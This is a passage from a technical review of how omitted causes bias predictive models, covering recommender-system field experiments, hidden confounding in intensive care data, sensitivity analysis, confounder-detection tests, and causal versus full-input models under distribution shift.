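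The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, and argue that the number of groups would still be very large. They treat the outcomes in a group as about equally attainable. But a group as broad as "the power stays on" contains so many outcomes that a capable system could almost always achieve one of them, which would bring p close to 1. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that some fixed objectives are dangerous than that all practical ones are.

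Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting a system's capability by the right amount can make an imperfect objective useful. This matches the recommender example, where the best point comes well before the end. Developers already apply such limits when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its original behaviour. They leave open when continual revision would prevent catastrophe.

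Wang and Huang give a reason to expect checking itself to become harder as AI agents gain tools. Each tool an agent can use adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools require at least 55 checks and 100 tools at least 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows as quickly, the share of behaviour it covers tends towards zero. The count of checks gives every interaction equal weight, but developers could concentrate on those most likely to cause harm.

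### Evidence from deployed recommenders

Social media platforms rank posts largely by predicted engagement, so their feeds are a natural test of the effects of an incomplete objective. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. A ranking system can therefore affect more than engagement, although this result does not show that it drives anything to a minimum.

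Engagement also differs from what users say they want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, a 2025 audit of Twitter, describes an earlier comparison in which the platform's algorithm showed more emotional and hostile content than a chronological feed, though users did not necessarily prefer it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources but did not engage with them more. Feeds based on their stated preferences differed more from the engagement-maximising feed than a random feed did.

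The largest test of alternatives suggests that the trade-off can be mild. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five ranking methods that favoured content such as constructive posts and reliable news. Taken together, the methods reduced an index of hostility between political parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.

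These results count against the assumption that every improvement in an omitted attribute must reduce engagement. But the changes were small and applied only to desktop computers. The researchers also found no effect on well-being, and participants reported more negative experiences. A small change to an existing feed is weak evidence of what would happen if a platform optimised engagement as far as possible.

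Another experiment shows that when a platform tries to protect users' sleep without changing its objective, late-night use can rise. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large Chinese short-video platform whose central business measure is engagement. For a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos of celebrities telling people to go to sleep to a random tenth of users between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

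Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the recommender learned from the videos. Some users liked celebrity content more than the system had estimated, so it later showed them more of it. The objective still omitted sleep, and the campaign had supplied better data for maximising engagement. The study measured use, not sleep or satisfaction, so some users may have been glad of the extra videos. But the campaign still failed to reduce late-night use, which was its stated aim.

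Averages can hide who benefits from a recommender. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings made consumers substantially better off than a uniform list of bestsellers. The gains were uneven, which is consistent with the inference about groups but is much weaker evidence for it than a loss concentrated on the people an objective omits would be.

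An objective can be revised while a system is in use if the missing attribute is recorded in data. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) describes two field experiments with job recommenders. The first compared rankings based on job seekers' preferences, on their chances of being hired, and on both. The researchers used the results to design new algorithms for the second experiment, including one that added information about job applications. This was possible because applications and hires are recorded. A platform that wanted to add community well-being to its objective would first have to find a way to measure it.

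## Whether data can reveal that a cause is missing

Every remedy described so far depends on someone noticing that a cause is missing. If developers could detect this in the records they already have, they could check those first and pay for new measurements only where they found a cause missing. Otherwise, they need knowledge from outside the data, such as a doctor's explanation or an experiment. Slice discovery works only if the inputs contain some trace of the missing cause, while causal methods rest on assumptions that developers cannot confirm from the records.

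A single set of ordinary records generally cannot settle the matter, because more than one causal explanation can fit it exactly.

### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose an intensive care unit records which patients go on a ventilator and which die. Doctors ventilate half the patients. Of these, 34% die, compared with 22% of the rest. The table gives two explanations. In one, half the patients are severely ill, but nobody records severity. In the other, no cause is missing, and doctors in effect choose whom to ventilate at random.

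| Explanation | Patients | Share ventilated | Deaths with ventilation | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden severity | Severe (50%) | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Hidden severity | Mild (50%) | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Nothing missing | All | 50% | 34% | 22% |

Under the hidden-severity explanation, four-fifths of the ventilated patients are severe cases, so their death rate is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.34. For the other patients it is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.22. Both explanations produce the same records, so a million more patients would not help tell them apart. Yet ventilation lowers the risk of death by an average of 7.5 percentage points under the hidden-severity explanation and raises it by 12 points under the other.

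In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) used three large intensive care databases to estimate how mechanical ventilation affected deaths among the patients who received it. After they adjusted for age, sex, vital signs and a standard severity score, ventilation appeared to increase deaths in all three databases. They treat this as a near-certain sign of hidden confounding, because experts would strongly reject the idea that ventilators harm the patients doctors choose for them. The evidence for a missing cause therefore came from medical knowledge, since nothing in the databases ruled out the possibility that ventilation was harmful.

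Recording more variables does not necessarily settle whether a cause is missing. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that when the errors left after adjustment follow a normal distribution with constant variance, a hidden confounder of any strength, short of explaining everything, could have produced the same data. Other datasets sometimes narrow the possibilities.

A missing cause unrelated to treatment is no easier to find. In the heart condition example, 24% of adults go into hospital in a year, which would also happen if everyone had a risk of 0.24. A second year of records does not settle whether there is a hidden condition. If the condition persists and the years are otherwise independent, 7.2% of adults go into hospital in both years, compared with 5.8% if everyone has the same risk. But the higher figure could also arise without a hidden condition, if a hospital stay left people frailer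 and raised their risk the next year to 0.30, compared with 0.22 for everyone else.

### What a performance gap shows

Developers often check a model for problems by comparing its performance across groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* explains why performance can differ between groups even when the model is as good as it could be.

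Suppose the risk of a disease depends only on a test result. The risk is 60% for people with a high result and 10% for people with a low one. A model is given the test result, predicts these risks exactly and flags everyone with a high result. In group A, 20% of people have a high result, compared with 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true cases flagged | 60% | 90% |
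| Share of healthy people flagged | 10% | 40% |
| Share of people classified wrongly | 16% | 28% |

All three measures differ between the groups, although the model is not missing a variable that would explain the difference. The gap disappears when an evaluator compares people with the same test result. In both groups, the model is wrong for 40% of people with a high result and 10% of people with a low result. If the evaluator weights the people in group A so that their test results match those in group B, their error rate becomes 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 28%, the same as group B's.

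The right comparison depends on why the groups differ. The paper uses causal graphs of several possible reasons to show what each implies for the best model that does not use group membership. In the first two rows below, the inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease. In the last two, they are signs of the outcome, as a cough is a sign of pneumonia.

| How the groups differ | Calibration in each group | Performance is equal among people with the same |
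|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different inputs, but the same risk at each input | Good | Inputs |
| Outcome shift: same inputs, but an unrecorded cause differs in frequency | Generally poor | Neither inputs nor outcome |
| Label shift: the outcome differs in frequency, but its signs are the same | Generally poor | Outcome |
| Presentation shift: the outcome is equally common, but its signs differ | Generally poor | Neither inputs nor outcome |

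A gap between groups that remains among people with the same inputs is better evidence of a missing cause than a raw gap in accuracy, because it means that group membership carries information the inputs lack. But outcome shift and presentation shift can look alike in the data, and only outcome shift involves an unrecorded cause of the outcome. To distinguish them, an evaluator has to know from medicine or some other field whether the inputs are causes or signs of the outcome, because the evaluation can't show this.

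A model can also perform equally well across groups while missing a cause. If the heart condition is equally common in men and women, the model that omits it is calibrated for both sexes.

The comparison can also fail when some people are missing from the data. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups fall ill, and the database includes everyone except half of the ill people in one group, who never reach a hospital. That group's recorded risk is 0.10 / 0.90, or about 11%. A model that uses group membership will predict 11% for the group and pass every calibration check within the database, but its prediction will be 9 percentage points too low for the group as a whole. The database would show the same figures if the group's risk really were 11%.

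If people's inclusion in the data depends only on recorded inputs or group membership, a model that uses those variables still gives the right risks for the full population. If inclusion also depends on the outcome, an evaluator needs an explicit assumption about how people were selected.

### Controlling for too much or too little

Controlling for more variables can hide a disparity as well as explain it. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions* with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. Having a diploma had little relationship to job performance, and fewer Black employees than White employees had one.

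In their simplified version, nobody without a diploma gets promoted, and an employee with one has a chance of promotion equal to their rank in experience, from 0 to 1. Suppose that 70% of White employees and 30% of Black employees have a diploma, and that experience is distributed the same way in both groups. The promotion rates are then 35% and 15%. A regression that controls for experience alone shows the 20-point gap that the diploma rule created, but one that also controls for diplomas shows no racial difference, because employees with the same experience and education have the same chance of promotion.

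This is *included-variable bias*. Controlling for fewer variables to avoid it brings back omitted-variable bias. If Black employees also had less experience, a comparison that ignored experience would make the diploma rule appear responsible for a difference that the company could justify.

Jung and colleagues avoid having to choose the variables one at a time. In their main example, police officers decide whether to search a pedestrian they have stopped. The method has three steps:

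1. Use all the recorded facts to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon.
2. Compare search rates between racial groups, controlling only for that estimated risk. A recorded fact then counts as a justification only to the extent that it predicts a weapon.
3. Calculate how far the result could change if the estimated risks are wrong.

Applied to 2.2 million stops in New York City, the method showed that traditional tests of discrimination can substantially underestimate disparities.

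The third step is needed because officers may react to behaviour they never write down. It assumes that true and estimated risks differ by at most ε on average, and finds the largest and smallest disparities that this allows. The records narrow the range somewhat, because the average true risk of the people searched in each group should match the share of them found with a weapon. But someone still has to choose ε, and even a small ε allows large errors for some people. If ε is 1 percentage point, the estimates could be exact for 95% of people and wrong by 20 points for the rest.

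Near-random assignment of cases to judges can replace part of this guesswork. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used such assignment among the New York judges described earlier to estimate defendants' average risk of misconduct by race. Those averages let them remove omitted-variable bias from the comparison of release rates without listing everything the judges saw. About two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates was due to the disparate impact of the judges' decisions.

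### How strong a missing cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis sets aside the question of whether a cause is missing and asks what difference it could make. Let θ be the true effect of a treatment D on an outcome Y, and let θ_s be the estimate from a regression that leaves out a confounder U. When the treatment has a constant effect that adds to the effects of everything else, the bound of Chernozhukov and colleagues is

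|θ − θ_s| ≤ |ρ| × √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S.

U explains a share R²_D of the variation in treatment that the recorded inputs leave unexplained, and a share R²_Y of the variation in the outcome that the inputs and treatment leave unexplained. ρ is the correlation between the errors that U causes in the two equations, and a cautious researcher sets it to 1. S is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome divided by that of the unexplained part of the treatment. Only S can be calculated from the records.

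In the ventilator example, someone who knows only that doctors ventilate half of the patients faces a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Someone who also knows each patient's severity faces 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Severity therefore explains 36% of the variation in treatment. It also explains 8.5% of the remaining variation in deaths, and S is √(0.198 / 0.25) = 0.89. The largest possible bias is

√(0.085 × 0.36 / 0.64) × 0.89 = 0.195.

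In the records, ventilation appears to raise the risk of death by 12 percentage points. Subtracting 19.5 gives a reduction of 7.5 points, which is exactly the true average effect if severity is hidden. The bound shows that a confounder this strong would be enough to reverse the conclusion, but it doesn't show that hidden severity is the right explanation.

Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the method to 401(k) plans, the tax-advantaged retirement accounts that some American employers offer. In a 1991 survey, people eligible for a plan had $19,559 more in net financial assets than people who were not. Adjusting for income, age, education and other recorded facts reduced the difference to about $9,000. But employers that offer these plans may differ from other employers in unrecorded ways, and many match part of what their employees save.

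The researchers reasoned that matching contributions of up to 5% of salary over three years might explain 3% of the total variation in assets. The recorded variables already explain 28%, so that 3% is about 4% of the remainder (0.03 / 0.72). They also assumed that unrecorded features of employers could explain about 3% of the remaining variation in eligibility. The bias could then be as large as $4,196. After subtracting that bias and allowing for sampling error, the effect would still be at least $2,497.

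The reported *robustness value* is 5.4%, which means that a confounder explaining less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets could not bring the lower confidence limit down to zero. By the same formula, a confounder that explained 10% of both could create a bias of more than $12,000, which exceeds the estimated effect.

The conclusion is only as reliable as the judgement about employers. Researchers often support such judgements by arguing that the missing cause is unlikely to matter more than the most important recorded one. That argument would be wrong in the heart condition example, where breathlessness, the only recorded input, explains 1.2% of the variation in hospital admissions and the missing condition explains 6.8% of what remains.

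The robust risk scores described earlier limit how far hidden information can change any person's odds of treatment. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that a weaker assumption is enough to limit the bias in an average effect, because that bias depends only on how much variation the hidden information explains on average. But the weaker assumption can miss concentrated error. If only 1% of adults have the heart condition, the condition explains about 1% of the variation in admissions, however large the error is for those few.

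In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) use a similar bound to estimate how badly a language model might perform on text from a new source. The omitted variables include facts about the people who wrote or labelled the text, and anything lost when the model converts the text to numbers. Researchers cannot estimate the strength of these variables from the original data, but once they have some correct labels from the new source, they can adjust the assumed strength until the worst-case error matches the observed error. This lets them infer the strength instead of guessing it, provided that the relationship between the full set of variables and the labels has not changed.

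### A test that needs only one dataset

Some researchers hope to detect a confounder directly. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unobserved Confounders*, propose a test that requires neither an experiment nor data from several places. Let W stand for the treatment and the recorded inputs together. The test fits the same kind of flexible curve g to the outcome twice, choosing the curves that minimise

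- E[(Y − g(W))²], the ordinary squared error;
- E[(Y − g(W))² × ‖W‖²], where cases with large values of W count for more.

If g can represent the true effect of W and everything else is independent noise, both fits should recover the same curve. A hidden confounder changes the relationship between W and Y. If g cannot represent the changed relationship, the best-fitting curve depends on how the cases are weighted, so the two fits give different curves. The test reports a confounder when the difference is too large to be chance.

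The curve therefore has to be flexible enough to capture the true effect of W but not flexible enough to fit the confounder's contribution too. A fully flexible curve would equal E[Y | W] in both fits, whether or not there was a confounder. In the ventilator example, any regression that estimates a separate death rate for each treatment group gives 34% and 22% under any positive weights, so comparing two fits cannot reveal a confounder. If the curve is too rigid, the fits can differ even when there is no confounder. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier linear test because it treats curvature as evidence of confounding.

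The test also assumes that the confounder's effect adds to the other effects and that the inputs do not follow a normal distribution. When the confounder and the inputs are jointly normal and all effects are linear, the confounder's contribution is linear in W, so both fits absorb it.

To evaluate the test, the researchers took real records of twin births but generated the treatment and outcome by formula, using three recorded variables and three hidden ones. With 1,000 cases in each trial, the test raised no false alarms when there was no confounding. It detected confounding more than 95% of the time when the hidden variables had at least as much weight in the formulas as the recorded ones. At a quarter of that weight, it did no better than chance. It also raised no false alarms in an experiment with the wrong kind of curve. That result is encouraging, but the formulas in these experiments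 were simple and satisfied the test's other assumptions.

A positive result would not identify the confounder or show how strong it is. Because the test is for confounders, it would also miss a cause that is unrelated to the treatment and the inputs, even though such a cause concentrates error as much as any other.

Other tests compare several environments, such as hospitals. A method that Karlsson and Krijthe published in 2023 assumes that how hospitals choose treatments and how patients respond vary independently across hospitals. One patient's treatment should then not help predict the outcome of another patient at the same hospital, once the researcher accounts for both patients' records and the other patient's own treatment. If it does, a likely reason is that hospitals that ventilate more people have patients who are sicker in some way the records don't show. But the assumption would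 also fail if well-funded hospitals ventilated more patients and had better nursing. The method also needs environments that differ, and it failed completely when Chen and colleagues tested it on data where every environment worked the same way.

### Asking the people who made the decisions

Plečko and colleagues observe that a hidden confounder must have been available to the person who chose the treatment, or it could not have affected the choice. Doctors find it hard to list every unrecorded factor that influences both ventilation and survival, but they may find it easier to compare two patients with similar records and explain why only one went on a ventilator.

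If the ventilated patient in a pair has a worse severity score, a doctor will probably mention the score, which is already in the data. The researchers therefore propose pairing patients who match on every recorded variable or who have the same estimated probability of ventilation. Another option is to choose a ventilated patient who looks healthier than the unventilated one on every recorded measure, so that only something unrecorded could explain the decision.

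In the ventilator example, 80% of ventilated patients and 20% of the others are severe cases. If one patient is picked at random from each group, the ventilated patient is more severely ill 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and less severely ill 4% of the time. A doctor comparing the two patients would therefore have reason to consider severity in most pairs. Plečko and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that each hidden factor makes treatment more likely and that patients who are worse in one hidden respect tend to be worse in others.

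They first tested the matching on a partly artificial dataset built from a Boston hospital's records. They hid ten conditions mentioned in the clinical notes and simulated treatment decisions that depended on them. Pairs matched on the recorded variables were the most likely to point to a hidden condition, and random pairs the least. Choosing pairs in which the ventilated patient looked healthier also worked well on this dataset, but in a separate simulation it did worse than exact matching when hidden and recorded severity were strongly correlated.

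No doctors took part in the test on real decisions. The researchers trained a language model to predict ventilation from the records and clinical notes, and selected 2,000 matched pairs of patients. For each pair, they looked for medical concepts that appeared only in the ventilated patient's notes. They deleted each concept in turn and counted it as a candidate if the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than 1 percentage point.

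They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent candidates to be clinically plausible confounders, including pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and bleeding in the skull. That high proportion is not very impressive, since many of the conditions in intensive care notes are plausible reasons for ventilation. In a more demanding check, adjusting for the candidates did not remove the apparent harm from ventilators, and none of the new estimates differed significantly from the original one.

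Plečko and colleagues suspect the problem is the notes, which mention even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients. Interviews with doctors might work better, but doctors may act on impressions they cannot put into words, or give reasons that did not drive the decision. The study is stronger evidence for the way of choosing pairs than for the claim that the answers will fix an estimate.

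### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups at the same inputs | Recorded groups, and knowledge of how people entered the data | Evidence that group membership stands for something unrecorded |
| Sensitivity analysis | A judgement about how strong a missing cause could be | A range for the true effect |
| Kernel regression test | One dataset, a suitable curve and additive confounding | Evidence of a confounder, but not its name or strength |
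| Comparing environments | Several settings that differ in independent ways | Evidence of a confounder |
| Random assignment | An experiment or something close to one | An estimate free of confounding, and so the size of the bias |
| Asking decision-makers | People who can explain their choices | Names of variables that may be missing |

The methods are more useful together. Doctors' answers are weak evidence of confounding, but a developer can use them to choose what to measure. An intensive care unit could ask its doctors about matched pairs, record the factor they mention most often for a few hundred new patients, and use that sample to estimate the shares of variation that a developer would otherwise have to assume in a sensitivity analysis. This would still miss a heart condition that no doctor had noticed, directly or through its symptoms, because such a condition could not have influenced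 whom the doctors treated.

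## Whether causal models or fuller inputs predict better in new populations

A developer who suspects a cause is missing but cannot find it still has to choose among the recorded inputs. The choice matters most when the developer applies the model to a new population, such as another state's residents or another hospital's patients, because models usually lose accuracy there.

Some researchers would keep only the inputs that cause the outcome. Smoking harms the heart wherever people live, but a symptom or a billing code may mean different things in different places. Others would use every available input, since one that does not cause the outcome may still carry information about a cause.

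The causal position has a mathematical basis, which Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out before testing it. Let Q be any population in which the inputs have changed, by any amount, but the process that turns them into the outcome has not. The causal model then has the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))],

where ℓ is the loss on one case. The result requires X to include every direct cause of Y. It also concerns only the worst case, so another model may do better in any population that differs less.

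### How an omitted cause changes the relation

Prashant and Ribeiro (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write the relation between inputs and outcome as an average over an unrecorded confounder Z:

P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X).

The first factor can be the same everywhere, but the second depends on how common Z is among people with a given X. The relation between X and Y can therefore differ between two places even if every cause works the same way in both.

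Suppose the figures in the heart condition example describe non-smokers in one city, and smoking adds 0.1 to anyone's risk of going into hospital. In a second city, 30% of people have the condition instead of 10%, and nothing else differs. Among breathless non-smokers there, the risk is 0.449 instead of 0.32, because 62% of them have the condition instead of 30%. Among non-smokers who aren't breathless, it is 0.247 instead of 0.213.

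A third city has the original 10%, but polluted air makes 60% of people without the condition breathless, instead of 19%. The table compares two models trained in the first city. The causal model uses only smoking, and the full model adds breathlessness, which does not itself cause admissions.

| Non-smokers | First city | Second city | Third city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true risk | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
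| Average prediction, causal model | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Average prediction, full model | 0.24 | 0.252 | 0.279 |
| Mean squared error, causal model | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.182 |
| Mean squared error, full model | 0.180 | 0.215 | 0.185 |

The causal model estimates the effect of smoking correctly in all three cities, but in the second it underestimates risk by 0.08 on average. The full model does somewhat better there because it predicts a higher risk for breathless people, and more people are breathless. In the third city, the causal model predicts better because breathlessness is a worse sign of the condition. Which model predicts better depends on whether the new population differs in the omitted cause or in how the recorded signs relate to that cause.

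### Sixteen prediction tasks

To find out which kind of difference dominates in practice, Nastl and Hardt assembled 16 tasks from data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models on one part of the population and tested them on another, such as a different racial group.

For each task, the researchers sorted the inputs using published studies. In the diabetes task, they classified only four of the 25 inputs as causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" inputs added those with a plausible or two-way influence on diabetes, such as obesity and diet. The full set also included consequences of diabetes, such as high blood pressure.

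Allowing for statistical error, models with all the inputs were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, in both the original population and the new one. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to the new population. The causal models lost less in only one task, hospital mortality, where they only predicted the more common outcome.

Adding consequences of the outcome to the causal inputs also improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks that had them. Models that used only these consequences predicted no better than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population.

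In the eight tasks with enough training populations to apply specialised causal methods, none of these methods beat standard models that used the arguably causal inputs. One such method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation of the inputs that has the same relation to the outcome in every training population. Algorithms for discovering causes from data rarely returned any. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses cause and effect.

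The one exception was the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in the new population. That skill is plainly a cause of the result, so the exception is not evidence for causal models.

The narrow causal sets held very little information, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to causation. In the two intensive care tasks, they contained 5 of 7,491 inputs. The arguably causal sets give a fairer comparison, and in 15 of the 16 tasks their loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full sets. The study is strong evidence against discarding inputs because they are not causes, but it does not show that non-causal inputs make a model more stable.

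### Replies from causal researchers

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and full models. Many inputs labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had the least stable relation to the outcome, while the relation for many non-causal inputs hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, either of which means that the conditions of the causal theorem did not hold.

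They also simulated a case in which causal inputs win, with the formula

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is 1 in the training data. Take a single r, set a and b to 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with variance 1. In a new population, the full model's mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)² and the causal model's is 1 + s². If s changes to −1, the errors are 5 and 2. But the full model is better whenever s stays above one half, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength before the causal model gains anything.

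Salaudeen (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly argues that a test dataset can show the advantage of causal methods only if its misleading correlations reverse or weaken enough in the new population. Nastl and Hardt also needed a strong change to show this advantage in their own simulations, and they ask proponents of causal methods to produce real datasets where the methods succeed.

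These replies support the theory of using only causal inputs better than the practice. A developer would have to identify those inputs from the same kind of expert knowledge that Nastl and Hardt used, and would run into the same unmeasured confounders.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the result to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between places. For example, each US state has its own economic policies, which may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with X within every place, but a model trained on the pooled data predicts that it falls as X rises. Adding a recorded variable that the confounder influences improves the predictions, as breathlessness did in the second city.

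They also compared the input sets on eight public datasets. The table shows average accuracy in the new populations. Like IRM, VREx is a method for learning relations that hold across populations.

| Method | Causal inputs | Arguably causal inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
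| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The narrow causal set performed worst with every method, but three of the five methods did slightly better with the arguably causal inputs than with all inputs. These figures average five random settings of each method, whereas Nastl and Hardt picked the best of many tuned models. The advice to use all inputs may therefore depend on careful tuning.

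The claim that hidden confounding is present is less certain than these accuracy figures. Reddy and colleagues infer it from measured differences across places in the inputs, the outcome and the relation between them, but these could also arise if the effects of recorded causes vary. Nastl and Hardt give an example: smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California. The central proposition in Reddy and colleagues' paper also combines two inequalities that can both hold only if they are equalities, so it covers a narrower case than its wording suggests.

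### What happened when researchers added a missing variable

The dispute so far concerns inputs that developers already have. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected a new one in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. Their test collection, WhyShift, covers income, moving house, public health insurance, taxi journeys and road accidents. They split each loss of accuracy into a part due to differences in the inputs and a part due to differences in how the inputs relate to the outcome.

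In 169 pairs of places, accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome accounted for more than half of the fall. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables, such as local economic conditions, caused this change. They compared 22 algorithms, including worst-group training and methods designed for fairness, and found that the ranking varied between pairs. Tree-based models were often the most accurate in the new place, but their accuracy fell about as much as other models' did.

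In their case study, a model trained on census data from California predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its accuracy was 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico. To find where the relation differed, they used the following steps:

1. Weight the people in both places so that they have the same mix of inputs, in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in the two places.
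2. Train one model on each weighted sample.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions.

The tree identified college-educated people working roughly full time in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Many of these jobs depend on communication, and Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico, so the researchers added each person's English proficiency from the census source. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7%, and the accuracy loss fell from 10.3 points to 2.1.

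In California, adding the new variable raised accuracy only from 81.7% to 81.8%, so a developer who tested it there would have seen almost no reason to collect it. A missing cause can have little effect on average accuracy in one population and a large effect in another.

English proficiency helped in one place but made no significant difference when the researchers applied the model to South Dakota, where accuracy had fallen by 9.9 points. If nobody can identify the missing variable, adding cases from the new population can help. Adding 250 people from the group the tree had picked out improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 people chosen at random.

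The case study suggests that which variables a dataset contains can matter more than how a developer selects among them. It does not show whether causal models or fuller inputs predict better in new populations, because English proficiency is both a plausible cause of income and an additional input.

### Models pre-trained on many tables

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained on many tables. It makes predictions for a new table by reading labelled examples from it, without further training. Developers often generate the training tables from simulated causal systems, so one might expect the models to be more robust.

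The evidence so far does not show whether causal models or fuller inputs predict better in new populations. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on predicting loan repayment, voting and lead levels in children's blood. It reports that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 when the population changed, least for voters in a different region and most for children from households at a different level of poverty.

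Models that did better in the original population also tended to do better in the new one, as with older methods. Loza and colleagues found no clear advantage for any type of pre-training, but their categories are doubtful because they group Google's TabFM with models trained on real tables while describing its training data as synthetic. They also gave every model the full set of inputs, so they did not test whether the models would do better with causal inputs alone.

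### Shortcut learning as an omitted cause

With images, a developer cannot simply leave out the non-causal inputs, because a scan contains them along with the causal ones. A network may rely on a feature that is correlated with the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere, like the chest drains described earlier. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Pfeuffer and colleagues treat it as omitted-variable bias and give the example of a network that infers sex from a brain scan.

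Removing the correlation between the network's predictions and the covariate is a common remedy that usually fails. For example, suppose a brain measurement X and age Z are jointly normal, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome is Y = X + Z + noise. The true effect of X is 1 per unit, but a model without age predicts 1.6X because its coefficient on X also includes 0.6 of the effect of age.

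One method subtracts the part of the finished predictions that age can predict. This gives 1.6X − 0.96Z, or 1.6(X − 0.6Z). The result is uncorrelated with age, but the slope is still 1.6 because the model learned the wrong slope before the subtraction.

Other methods penalise correlation with age during training. If the average prediction must be the same at every age, the network in this example has to give everyone the same prediction, because any other function of X would vary with age. The penalty therefore removes all the useful information in the scan along with the bias.

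Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a general limit. Let f_X be the true effect of the image and m(Z) = E[f_X(X) | Z] the part of it that the covariate predicts. For any function g whose average is zero at every value of Z,

E[(g − f_X)²] = E[(g − (f_X − m(Z)))²] + E[m(Z)²].

Such a function therefore misses the true effect by at least E[m(Z)²], which is 0.36 in the example. That part may be worth keeping because age-related changes in the brain can themselves affect disease risk.

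Removing the correlation does work in one special case, when the covariate is fully visible in the image, like a doctor's ink mark beside a suspicious mole. Both approaches then recover the part of the image's effect that the covariate does not predict.

### Refitting the last layer

The alternative is to tell the model the covariate and estimate both effects together. Training a whole network this way is unreliable, because a large network can reproduce the covariate's effect from the image and the data may not determine which part to credit. Pfeuffer and colleagues therefore re-estimate only the last layer, where the network adds up a limited number of learned features φ(X):

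1. Split the training data and train an ordinary network, without the covariates, on one part.
2. Run the other part through the network to obtain φ(X) for each case.
3. On that second part, fit Y = β₀ + φ(X)ᵀβ + f_Z(Z), with a penalty on large values of β.
4. Swap the parts, repeat the procedure and average the resulting models.
5. To predict for a new person, average the model's predictions over the distribution of Z instead of using that person's own value.

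With centred data, the third step gives

β̂ = (ΦᵀMΦ + λI)⁻¹ΦᵀMy,

where Φ holds the features, λ sets the penalty, and M removes whatever the covariates can predict. Because M acts before the model learns the slope, the estimate in the brain example is 1 instead of 1.6.

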